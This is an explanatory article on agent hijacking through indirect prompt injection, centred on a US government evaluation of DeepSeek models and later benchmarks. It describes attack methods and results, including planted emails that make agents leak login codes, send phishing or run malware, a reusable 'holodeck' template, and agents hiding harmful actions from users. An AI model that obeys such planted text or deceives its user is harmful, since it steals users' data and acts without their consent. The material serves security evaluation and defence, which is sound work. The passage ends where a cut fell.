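# Agent hijacking of DeepSeek models in the US government's 2025 evaluation

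## What is agent hijacking, and how is it measured?

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of the evaluation tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, files or a command line. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

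CAISI, as it was called in 2025, is an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models and works with the companies that make them. DeepSeek is an AI developer that became known worldwide in January 2025 for its R1 model. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A business can therefore use a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending any data to DeepSeek. Testers can also run the models themselves, as CAISI did with the later DeepSeek V4 on cloud processors it had set up.

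Agent hijacking is CAISI's term for an attack in which the attacker plants instructions in data that an agent is likely to read, such as an email, a file or a web page, so that the agent does the attacker's task. Security researchers class this as a form of indirect prompt injection.

### Why planted text can pass for an order

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, most people took it to mean a user typing a cleverly worded prompt into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) examined cases where someone other than the user supplies the text. They showed that instructions hidden on a web page could steer Bing's chatbot when it read the page, and argued that connecting models to outside sources blurs the distinction between data and instructions.

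The reason lies in how a model receives its input. A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. When the model runs as an agent, ordinary software builds that sequence, starting with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools, followed by the user's request. The model then writes a tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the end of the sequence, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is done.

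Markers in the model's input label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that these markers are the only separation between the parts. The same model processes a sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's email, and developers have trained it to follow instructions.

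Training can teach a model to give the labels weight, but other cues, such as writing style, also affect how it interprets text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. They then put an entire conversation under the user's label. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% to the model's reasoning and only 2% to user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the direct evidence comes from open models, though the proposed mechanism is not specific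 to them.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which is now mostly solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can stop this by passing the form's contents separately, so that the database never reads them as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent safeguard, because a model only predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack and limit the damage, but on this view they may never rule one out. Resistance to hijacking is then a matter of degree, and testers report it as a rate.

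For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The model calls the tool that reads the inbox. One message, sent by an attacker, instructs the assistant to forward a login code that the user has just received. The attacker has no access to the account or the assistant and only had to send an email. The tool returns all the messages together, and the software adds them to the sequence after the user's request.

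If the model treats the attacker's message as material to summarise, it reports that someone is asking for a login code, and no harm follows. If it treats the message as an order, it writes another tool call that sends the code to the attacker. The software carries out that call like any other because the user has given the assistant permission to send mail. The user may then get a normal summary and notice nothing, while an attacker who already has the password now has the code as well.

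Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

### How hijacking differs from jailbreaking

People often confuse hijacking with jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

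In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, working against the wishes of the company that made the model, and the usual worry is harm to the public, for instance from instructions for a weapon. In hijacking, the user is the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an outsider turning the system away from what its user intended, and gives the typical damage as stolen data, deleted files or emails sent without the user's authorisation.

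Hijacking also requires a different defence from harmful requests. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapon designs no matter who makes them. But forwarding an email is harmless in itself, and a useful assistant has to do it when its user asks. It becomes an attack only because of where the instruction came from, which models have trouble tracking. A model could therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. CAISI reported separate results for the two, and the "12 times" figure covers only hijacking.

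### AgentDojo

To measure hijacking, a tester needs an agent with a task, an attacker with a goal, and a way to tell whether the attacker achieved it. AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich, provides all three, and CAISI built its early work on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments containing invented emails, bank transactions, chat messages and hotel listings. Each environment has a list of user tasks (the legitimate jobs) and a list of injection tasks (the attacker's goals). The framework pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

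| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example of an injection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

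That makes 629 test cases in the first version. Later additions have taken the number past 900, by Hofer and colleagues' count.

In each test, the agent starts on the user's task and comes across the planted text somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, a short program inspects the environment, checking, for example, whether the outbox now holds a message to the attacker's address with the code in it. The designers avoided using another language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

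The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also records how many user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and how many it completes correctly under attack.

An attack's success rate can be low because the agent ignored the planted text or because it tried to obey and failed. One travel task asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and also to email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely, often did only one of the two, and the framework scored the task at 0%. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often could not complete the malicious task even after the injection had worked. A weaker model can therefore have a lower attack success rate than a stronger one without being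 better at ignoring injections.

### CAISI's experiments of January 2025

Eight months before its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI published experiments on a US model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI chose it because it was then among the best performers on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking. The model is long out of date, and its scores are weak evidence about current models.

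The model held up well against existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of the user tasks in the Workspace environment. They then tried the attacks on other user tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

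CAISI also thought AgentDojo's list of injection tasks left out some serious dangers, and it added three kinds:

- Running untrusted code. The agent gets a command line on a simulated computer, and the planted text tells it to download and run a program from an unknown address. An agent that complies has in effect given the attacker control of the machine.
- Mass data theft. The agent has to send large amounts of the user's data, such as every file in cloud storage, to a stranger.
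- Automated phishing. The agent has to write a personal email to everyone the user is due to meet, with a link that claims to lead to meeting notes.

Hijacks often succeeded in all three areas. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, publicly released its modified framework as *AgentDojo-Inspect* after fixing bugs and removing some poor tasks.

A further experiment measured five injection tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks, and the average gives every task the same weight regardless of how much harm it would do. The malicious script often succeeded and had severe consequences, while large-scale theft succeeded less often but would still do great damage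 when it did.

CAISI then ran each attack 25 times. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. An attacker can also usually send more than one email. With 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If an attack has probability p of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 57% and k at 25, that is practically 100%. CAISI measured 80%, which suggests that the 57% average combined attacks that worked quickly with others that hardly ever worked, even when repeated many times. For attacks in between, repetition greatly raises the chance of success. One that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

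### What a success rate belongs to

An attack success rate depends on the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts, as well as the model. In CAISI's results, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 11% or 81% depending on the attack, and 57% or 80% depending on the number of attempts.

Even small changes to an attack can affect how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a planted message succeeded against GPT-4o in about 46% of cases, but in about 23% when it addressed the user by the wrong name.

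Using the same attack on every model makes a comparison only partly fair, because the results can also depend on where the attack is placed. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo twice with the same planted text, once in the data that a tool returned and once in the tool's description. Between the first run and the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 8.8% to 74.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order.

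CAISI has since added some of this to its own method. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, CAISI tried 31 public attacks and used whichever worked best against each model in preliminary tests. It also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model.

Like the rates themselves, the ratio between two models' hijacking rates depends on the number of attempts. If an attack hijacks one hypothetical model 5% of the time and another 60% of the time, with the same odds in every test case, the second is 12 times as likely to be hijacked on a single attempt. Over 25 attempts, the chances of at least one hijacking rise to 72% and nearly 100%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

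## How did CAISI test DeepSeek's models, and what did it find?

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, from January 2025; R1-0528, an update from that May; and V3.1, from August. The American models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three from OpenAI: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss. Of the evaluation's 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance in areas such as software engineering and mathematics. The hijacking test was in a separate security group.

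NIST named R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so CAISI must also have tested R1 and V3.1 for security and found them less secure. V3.1 was the newest of the three and did best in the performance tests, so a developer who switched to it from R1-0528 to get a more capable agent would, on these results, have ended up with a less secure one. The hijacking figures for American models cover GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss. CAISI compared GPT-5-mini with V3.1 on cost, but the "12 times" figure does not include GPT-5-mini.

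### How CAISI ran the models

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarised the hijacking results task by task as background to a study of attacks on large numbers of agents. It described the evaluation as self-hosted, meaning that CAISI ran the models on servers it controlled. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) also reported that CAISI used local copies of the weights instead of the developers' services.

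That can't be true of every model, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 private, and an outside tester has to send prompts to a hosted service. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, it said it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own cloud servers. It also warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security.

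The operator of a hosted model can add filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. For the security tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. If it did the same in 2025, the filters could account for part of the gap between DeepSeek and the closed US models. A business choosing between them may not care, because it would get the filters with the US models, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how well DeepSeek trained its models. The results also don't carry over directly to DeepSeek's own app or paid service.

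### The tasks, the attacks and the scoring

The agents worked in a simulated environment derived from AgentDojo, the framework CAISI had used in its January experiments. Their data contained a planted instruction to send the user's login credentials to the attacker, send phishing emails, or download and run malware. Ticong described the credentials as two-factor login codes.

All three resemble injection tasks from January. The malware task needs an agent with a command line, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute had added in its modified version of AgentDojo. CAISI therefore probably used that version, or something close to it, to test DeepSeek's models.

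CAISI counted an agent as hijacked if it attempted the malicious action, such as running malware, even if a tool returned an error and stopped it from finishing. AgentDojo's usual scoring counts only attacks that achieve their goal. CAISI's rule suits a comparison between models of unequal ability, and CAISI had found that the best DeepSeek model trailed the best American one on almost every benchmark. Counting only completed attacks might have given DeepSeek lower hijacking rates because its models were less able to finish them, rather than because they were more secure.

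The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. Matsuoka notes that the figures do not come from adaptive red-teaming, in which testers tailor attacks to the model. CAISI itself had tailored attacks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months earlier, and then argued for adaptive testing because real attackers look for a new system's particular weaknesses.

The DeepSeek test is good evidence that R1-0528 was easy to hijack, since an agent that obeys a generic planted message has a serious weakness whatever else an attacker might try. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 and Opus 4 were hard to hijack, because the test did not include adaptive attacks, and an agent that ignores a generic message may still obey one written for that model.

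CAISI's later method deals with some of this. In the GLM-5.2 test, CAISI used four malicious tasks and hid the planted text in an email, a calendar event or a document. It chose the strongest public attack for each combination of task and hiding place, then measured the success rate on scenarios it had not used to make that choice.

### The rates

These are the shares of applicable runs in which agents attempted each action, as Matsuoka gives them, with the mean of the three tasks added:

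| Malicious action | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 (average) | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Downloading or running malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |
| Mean of the three | 44.7% | 3.7% | 34.3% |

Press accounts disagree about which DeepSeek model had the 48% phishing rate. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* attributes it to V3.1, and Matsuoka to R1-0528. NIST's "12 times" figure for R1-0528 supports Matsuoka, because with rates of 37% and 49% on the other two tasks, the model would need a phishing rate of roughly 40% to 52% to produce that figure. V3.1 could also have had a 48% rate, as gpt-oss did, so Daily Security Review isn't necessarily wrong. Ticong attributes the 37% rate for credentials to "R1", which is probably short for R1-0528,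 since the original R1 was a separate model in the evaluation.

Daily Security Review also reported that the leading US model sent no phishing emails. That is consistent with the 3% average if the other US model's rate was about 6%, in which case GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have differed noticeably.

Neither NIST's announcement nor Matsuoka's summary includes separate hijacking rates for R1 and V3.1, the number of runs behind each percentage, or error bars. CAISI described its results as preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

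### Where "12 times" comes from

NIST's phrase "on average" could be based on either of two calculations. The first compares the means, and R1-0528's 44.7% is about 12 times the US frontier models' 3.7%. The second averages the ratios for the three tasks. R1-0528 was about 9 times as likely to send out credentials, 16 times as likely to send phishing emails and 12 times as likely to attempt the malware task, which averages 12.5.

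The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the US average because that average is so low. If it had been one percentage point lower, R1-0528 would have come out about 17 times as likely to follow the planted instructions. If it had been one point higher, the figure would have been just under 10.

The number of runs therefore matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI ran each task 100 times with R1-0528 and 100 times with the two US models together. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 7 to 22. The difference between the two means, 41 percentage points, would be much more precise, with an interval of about 35 to 47. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, but the ratio of 12 would be a rough estimate.

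The ratio also has a ceiling, because no model can follow malicious instructions more than 100% of the time. A twelvefold difference is possible only if the comparison models follow them in no more than about 8.3% of runs. If stronger attacks raised the rate for GPT-5 and Opus 4 to 30%, DeepSeek's rate could be at most 3.3 times as high. The same models could therefore have a ratio of 12 on one test and 3 on a harder one, even if the harder test hijacked every model more often.

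The absolute rates are more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. At the average rates in the table, an attacker who got the planted text in front of 1,000 agents could expect about 447 attempts at the malicious action if the agents were built on R1-0528, and about 37 if they were built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. Even 37 stolen login codes would be a good return for the attacker, because the emails cost almost nothing to send.

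### The American open-weight model

The phishing rate for gpt-oss was the same as R1-0528's, but gpt-oss did better on the other two tasks. Overall, R1-0528 was 1.3 times as likely as gpt-oss to attempt the attacker's task, and gpt-oss was about 9 times as likely as GPT-5 and Opus 4.

The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which American models are included. If gpt-oss were weighted equally with GPT-5 and Opus 4, the US average would rise from 3.7% to 13.9%, and the ratio would fall from 12 to about 3. NIST's announcement avoided this by comparing DeepSeek only with "frontier" models, a choice that critics would dispute. CAISI's full report did state that gpt-oss, an open-weight model, matched or exceeded the robustness of all the DeepSeek models.

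NIST calculated the ratio using the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. This choice favoured DeepSeek, because R1 or V3.1 would have given a larger ratio.

The advantage of gpt-oss over R1-0528 was largest on malware, with 28% for gpt-oss and 49% for R1-0528. Malware is also the most dangerous of the three tasks, so the overall ratio of 1.3 may understate the importance of this difference. Still, gpt-oss was closer to R1-0528 than to the closed American models on all three tasks. The figures fit a contrast between open-weight models and expensive closed ones at least as well as a contrast between Chinese and American AI, but one American open-weight model is too few to establish either explanation. The models also differ in training and price, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

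### Attempts and actual harm

The accounts, emails and computers in these tests were all simulated, so no real user lost anything. NIST reported that hijacked agents completed some attacks within the simulation, sending phishing emails, running malware and passing on login credentials. But the percentages also include attempts that the tools blocked, so the share of completed attacks may have been lower.

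The harm a hijacking attempt would do outside the laboratory depends on what the agent has permission to do. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for an agent with a hidden malicious rule to leak a secret. The agent must have access to the secret, something must trigger the rule, the agent must have the authority to act, it must have a way to send data out, and the attacker must be able to receive the data. The same reasoning applies to hijacking, with the planted text as the trigger. CAISI's test measured how readily a model responds to that trigger. The agent's owner largely controls its access, authority and ways of sending data out.

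A business can't read its own risk directly off CAISI's table, because that risk also depends on its other safeguards. Suppose a company lets an agent built on R1-0528 read email but has an employee approve every outgoing message. The agent might try to forward a login code nearly four times in ten, as it did in the test, but the employee could stop it each time. If another company gave an agent built on GPT-5 free use of the mailbox, it would see far fewer attempts, but nobody would be there to catch them. A model that rarely makes the attempt still leaves less for other safeguards to do.

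The rates are also not evidence that DeepSeek built in a weakness on purpose. As Matsuoka points out, the test measured how susceptible particular models were in a particular agent set-up, and did not look for a hidden backdoor or examine the developer's intentions. OpenAI's gpt-oss had a similar phishing rate, so an ordinary weakness is enough to explain DeepSeek's results.

### The separate jailbreaking result

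CAISI also tested jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST. That ratio of about 12 to 1 is almost the same as in the hijacking test, so the two results are easy to confuse. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. NIST's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, so the ranges may describe only some kinds of request. By CAISI's account, gpt-oss was not as ready as the DeepSeek models to help with most of the malicious requests, but in the hijacking test it attempted to send phishing emails on a stranger's instructions as often as R1-0528 did.

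## Do other tests bear the finding out?

Later tests mostly support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But they don't show a consistent twelvefold gap, and in several of them an American model had the highest hijacking rate. All the DeepSeek models tested are newer than R1-0528, so none of the tests repeats CAISI's comparison exactly.

### The Gray Swan competition

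The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

Participants saw a conversation in which a user had given an agent a job. They wrote the text for one place in the data the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and then hid this from the user in its reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of a summary of urgent mail.

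Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. DeepSeek V3.1 fell between them, with a higher rate than the Claude and GPT models. Because it can't process images, it was tested on only 29 of the 37 scenarios, leaving out those in which an agent operates a computer screen. Participants found a working attack for all 29, compared with 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5.

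The competition is the closest thing to a check on CAISI's 2025 test, because both included V3.1 and GPT-5. Dziemian and colleagues afterwards collected up to nine successful attacks against each model in each scenario. They collected 253 against V3.1 and 163 against GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had been tested in more scenarios.

The competition also removes one doubt about CAISI's comparison. Gray Swan asked companies to turn off the filters they normally put around hosted models, so filters are unlikely to explain why GPT-5 did better than V3.1. The competition was not a fully independent check, because staff of CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote its paper, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the agency's contribution to the method of analysis. But participants saw random labels instead of model names, so they could hardly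 have favoured one company.

The competition's rates are far lower than CAISI's, which reached 49% for R1-0528, mainly because every draft of an attack counted as an attempt. A participant who failed 24 times while refining an attack and then succeeded would have a 4% success rate. The need to hide the action lowered the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for its reply. On the other hand, participants could read the whole conversation, which a real attacker rarely can. The models' rankings are therefore easier to compare with CAISI's results than the percentages are.

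After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5.

If the generic attacks in CAISI's 2025 test mostly came from work on weaker models, they would have made GPT-5 and Opus 4 look more secure than they were.

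A few attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template told the agent it was inside a simulation, a "holodeck", and supplied a fake control panel. Near-identical versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked on many models, so part of V3.1's poor result may come from a few ideas that participants reused.

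### CAISI's later test

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only the model's abilities and cost, not hijacking. CAISI reported on hijacking again in July in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which also included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

CAISI calls the test HijackEval and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on its scenarios. They can still train on the 31 public attacks, none of which hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated search to tailor attacks to each model. With these attacks, it took more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than for the closed American ones.

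CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, which would put it ahead of DeepSeek V4. The evidence from tailored attacks is thin because they covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs of the search. The American models also benefited from their companies' filters.

Even so, GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks shows how much the choice of attacks matters. If CAISI had used only known attacks, as it did in 2025, no American model could have scored higher than this Chinese one.

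### Newer DeepSeek models on AgentDojo

Three academic groups have tested versions of DeepSeek V4 with AgentDojo, the framework from which CAISI derived its 2025 test. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentDojo's own attacks with adaptive ones, which a second language model rewrote after each failure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on defences but also tested a model without any. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried three planted instructions in each test case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

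| Test | Attacks | DeepSeek | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed | V4-Flash: 32.9% | GLM-5.1: 11.6%; MiniMax-M2.7: 16.1%; Qwen3.5-27B: 26.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Adaptive | V4-Flash: 47.8% | GLM-5.1: 17.5%; MiniMax-M2.7: 26.5%; Qwen3.5-27B: 32.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | Fixed | V4-Pro: under 10% | |
| Gong and colleagues | Fixed, three tries | V4.1-Flash: 5.9% | GLM-5.3: 4.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.3%; Claude Opus 5: 1.5%; Kimi K3: 1.5% |

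Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek only with other Chinese models. DeepSeek had the highest rate of the four, at 32.9%, and the lowest was 11.6%. A weakness common to all Chinese models would not explain that difference.

In Gong and colleagues' figures, V4.1-Flash's rate was about three times the average for the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. CAISI found a gap in the same direction, but a much larger one. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, did as well as Opus 5.

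The fall from 32.9% to 5.9% doesn't establish that DeepSeek fixed the problem between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, because Gong and colleagues planted each instruction without the persuasive wording that attackers usually add. They also used the models through the developers' own services instead of hosting them.

Low hijacking rates on fixed attacks can also mislead. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, Chen and colleagues found that the benchmark's own attacks hijacked V4-Flash in 3.2% of cases, while their adaptive attacks did so in 90.3%. Gong and colleagues tried instructions that stayed close to the user's task. For example, if the user wanted to schedule a payment of 50, the planted instruction was to schedule one of 51. These instructions succeeded more often than the standard ones on every model and changed the models' ranking.

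### The spread among American models

CAISI's American average in 2025 left out Google's models. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against injection, includes an automated attack on AgentDojo that allowed up to 800 tries in each of 80 test cases. The attack succeeded in 90.0% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% against GPT-5.5, an eightfold difference between two American models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition, so the "12 times" figure would probably have been lower if CAISI had included that model.

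OpenAI's models don't always do well either. In a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted text succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 66.2% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5%. The most effective attacks included changing the recipient of a confidential email and adding damaging admissions to a court filing. The open-weight gpt-oss had a lower rate than GPT-5.2, 30.9%, because it could handle less text at once and often missed the planted passage, not because it was better at ignoring instructions.

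### Requests from strangers

GPT-5.5 did worse than DeepSeek in one test, but that test measured something different from the US evaluation. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call resource hijacking, in which an outsider gets an agent to spend its owner's resources on the outsider's behalf. For example, a stranger might ask a company's agent to train a model on the company's processors. The agent never hands over a password, and running a training job is part of its ordinary work.

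These attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 70.0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the attacker asked for the resource itself or the means to control it, GPT-5.5 complied in 5.6% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 7.4%.

Zeng and colleagues mostly put the attacker's request where the user's request normally goes, whereas CAISI put it in data that a tool returned. The model then has little reason to distrust the request unless something identifies the sender. Their results show that agents rarely check whether a person is allowed to use a resource, which is a serious problem for an agent that strangers can message. These results don't contradict CAISI's finding about planted text.

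*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also gave agents most of its harmful orders directly. DeepSeek V3.2 carried out 71.5% of them, V4-Pro 69.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex 58.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 40.6%. These figures reflect obedience to a malicious user more than hijacking. For V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6, Zhang and colleagues also hid the orders in files, web pages and reusable instruction files, and found this generally made both models more likely to carry them out.

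### The software around the model

A hijacking rate also depends on the harness, the program that runs the model. Zeng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two harnesses. Attacks succeeded 84.1% of the time in OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, and 72.3% in OpenAI's Codex. The harness mattered less in the legal tasks in *DTap*, where attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time in OpenAI's own harness and 65.0% in OpenClaw. Both differences are much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

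DeepSeek has released its own harness. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran it 14,560 times with V4-Flash for the Chinese company Tencent. Attacks fully succeeded in 5% to 6% of runs, depending on the scoring method. The rate was 35.7% when the attacker only wanted the agent to output certain words, and 2.5% when the attacker needed it to act, for instance by sending an email or transferring money.

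The same model had a rate of 32.9% in Chen and colleagues' test with fixed attacks. The difference can't be attributed to DeepSeek's harness, because the attacks and tasks also differed and Ying and colleagues tried no other harness. Their results do show that the way files are handled affects whether attacks succeed. Instructions in invisible characters never succeeded when the testers supplied them as plain text, but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when they put them in a file for the software to extract.

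Software defences can matter far more than the choice of harness. When Chen and colleagues turned on an AgentDojo defence that restricts which tools the agent can use, the attack success rate against V4-Flash fell from 32.9% to 0.4%. Their adaptive attacks did no better against this defence. A company could therefore make an agent built on a weak model much safer, at least for jobs where it can tell in advance which tools the agent will need.

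### Which explanation fits best

The strongest evidence suggests that resistance to hijacking depends on training. *SecPO* trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to resist prompt injection. The success rate of the paper's adaptive attack fell from 81.3% to 8.8%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 11.3%, and the average cost of a successful attack rose from $0.88 to $34.90. Both versions have the same base model, developer and release date, so only the added training can account for the change.

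Training of this kind doesn't always work. An older method, Meta-SecAlign, only reduced Qwen's rate to 78.8%. Meta used SecAlign to train a 70-billion-parameter model against injection. Gong and colleagues found that standard attacks on that model succeeded in 3.2% of cases on document tasks, but planted instructions to make a small factual error succeeded in 36.7%. A model can learn to resist the attacks it was trained on without learning to ignore instructions in data generally.

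Open weights are a weaker explanation. Open-weight models generally did worse in the Gray Swan competition, and GLM-5.2 resisted tailored attacks less well than the closed American models did. But the retrained Qwen shows that a model anyone can download can be about as hard to hijack as a leading closed one. Open weights still help attackers, who can practise on a private copy.

Release dates also explain some of the differences between models. The attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the attacks in *SecPO* succeeded in 90% of cases against the still newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so progress against known attacks may not carry over to new ones. DeepSeek's V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 but less secure in CAISI's test.

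A model's developer is a better guide than its country to how easily it can be hijacked. Anthropic's largest models had low hijacking rates in every test here that included them, while Google's often had high ones. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI have at times matched the best American results. The most likely reason is that companies put different amounts of effort into training their models to resist prompt injection. If so, DeepSeek had done less of this training than OpenAI and Anthropic by 2025, and could catch up while still releasing its models' weights. This is an inference, because none of these tests examined how DeepSeek trained its models.

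## How political was the report, and which criticisms hold?

Politics determined whose models CAISI evaluated and how the Commerce Department presented the results. The hijacking test shows much less sign of political influence. A long critique by Eric Hartford, who develops open models, is mostly about spying and the safety of downloaded files, and has little bearing on the hijacking result. His criticism of the choice of models is stronger, because the results don't support the government's warning about foreign AI in general.

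### The office and its orders

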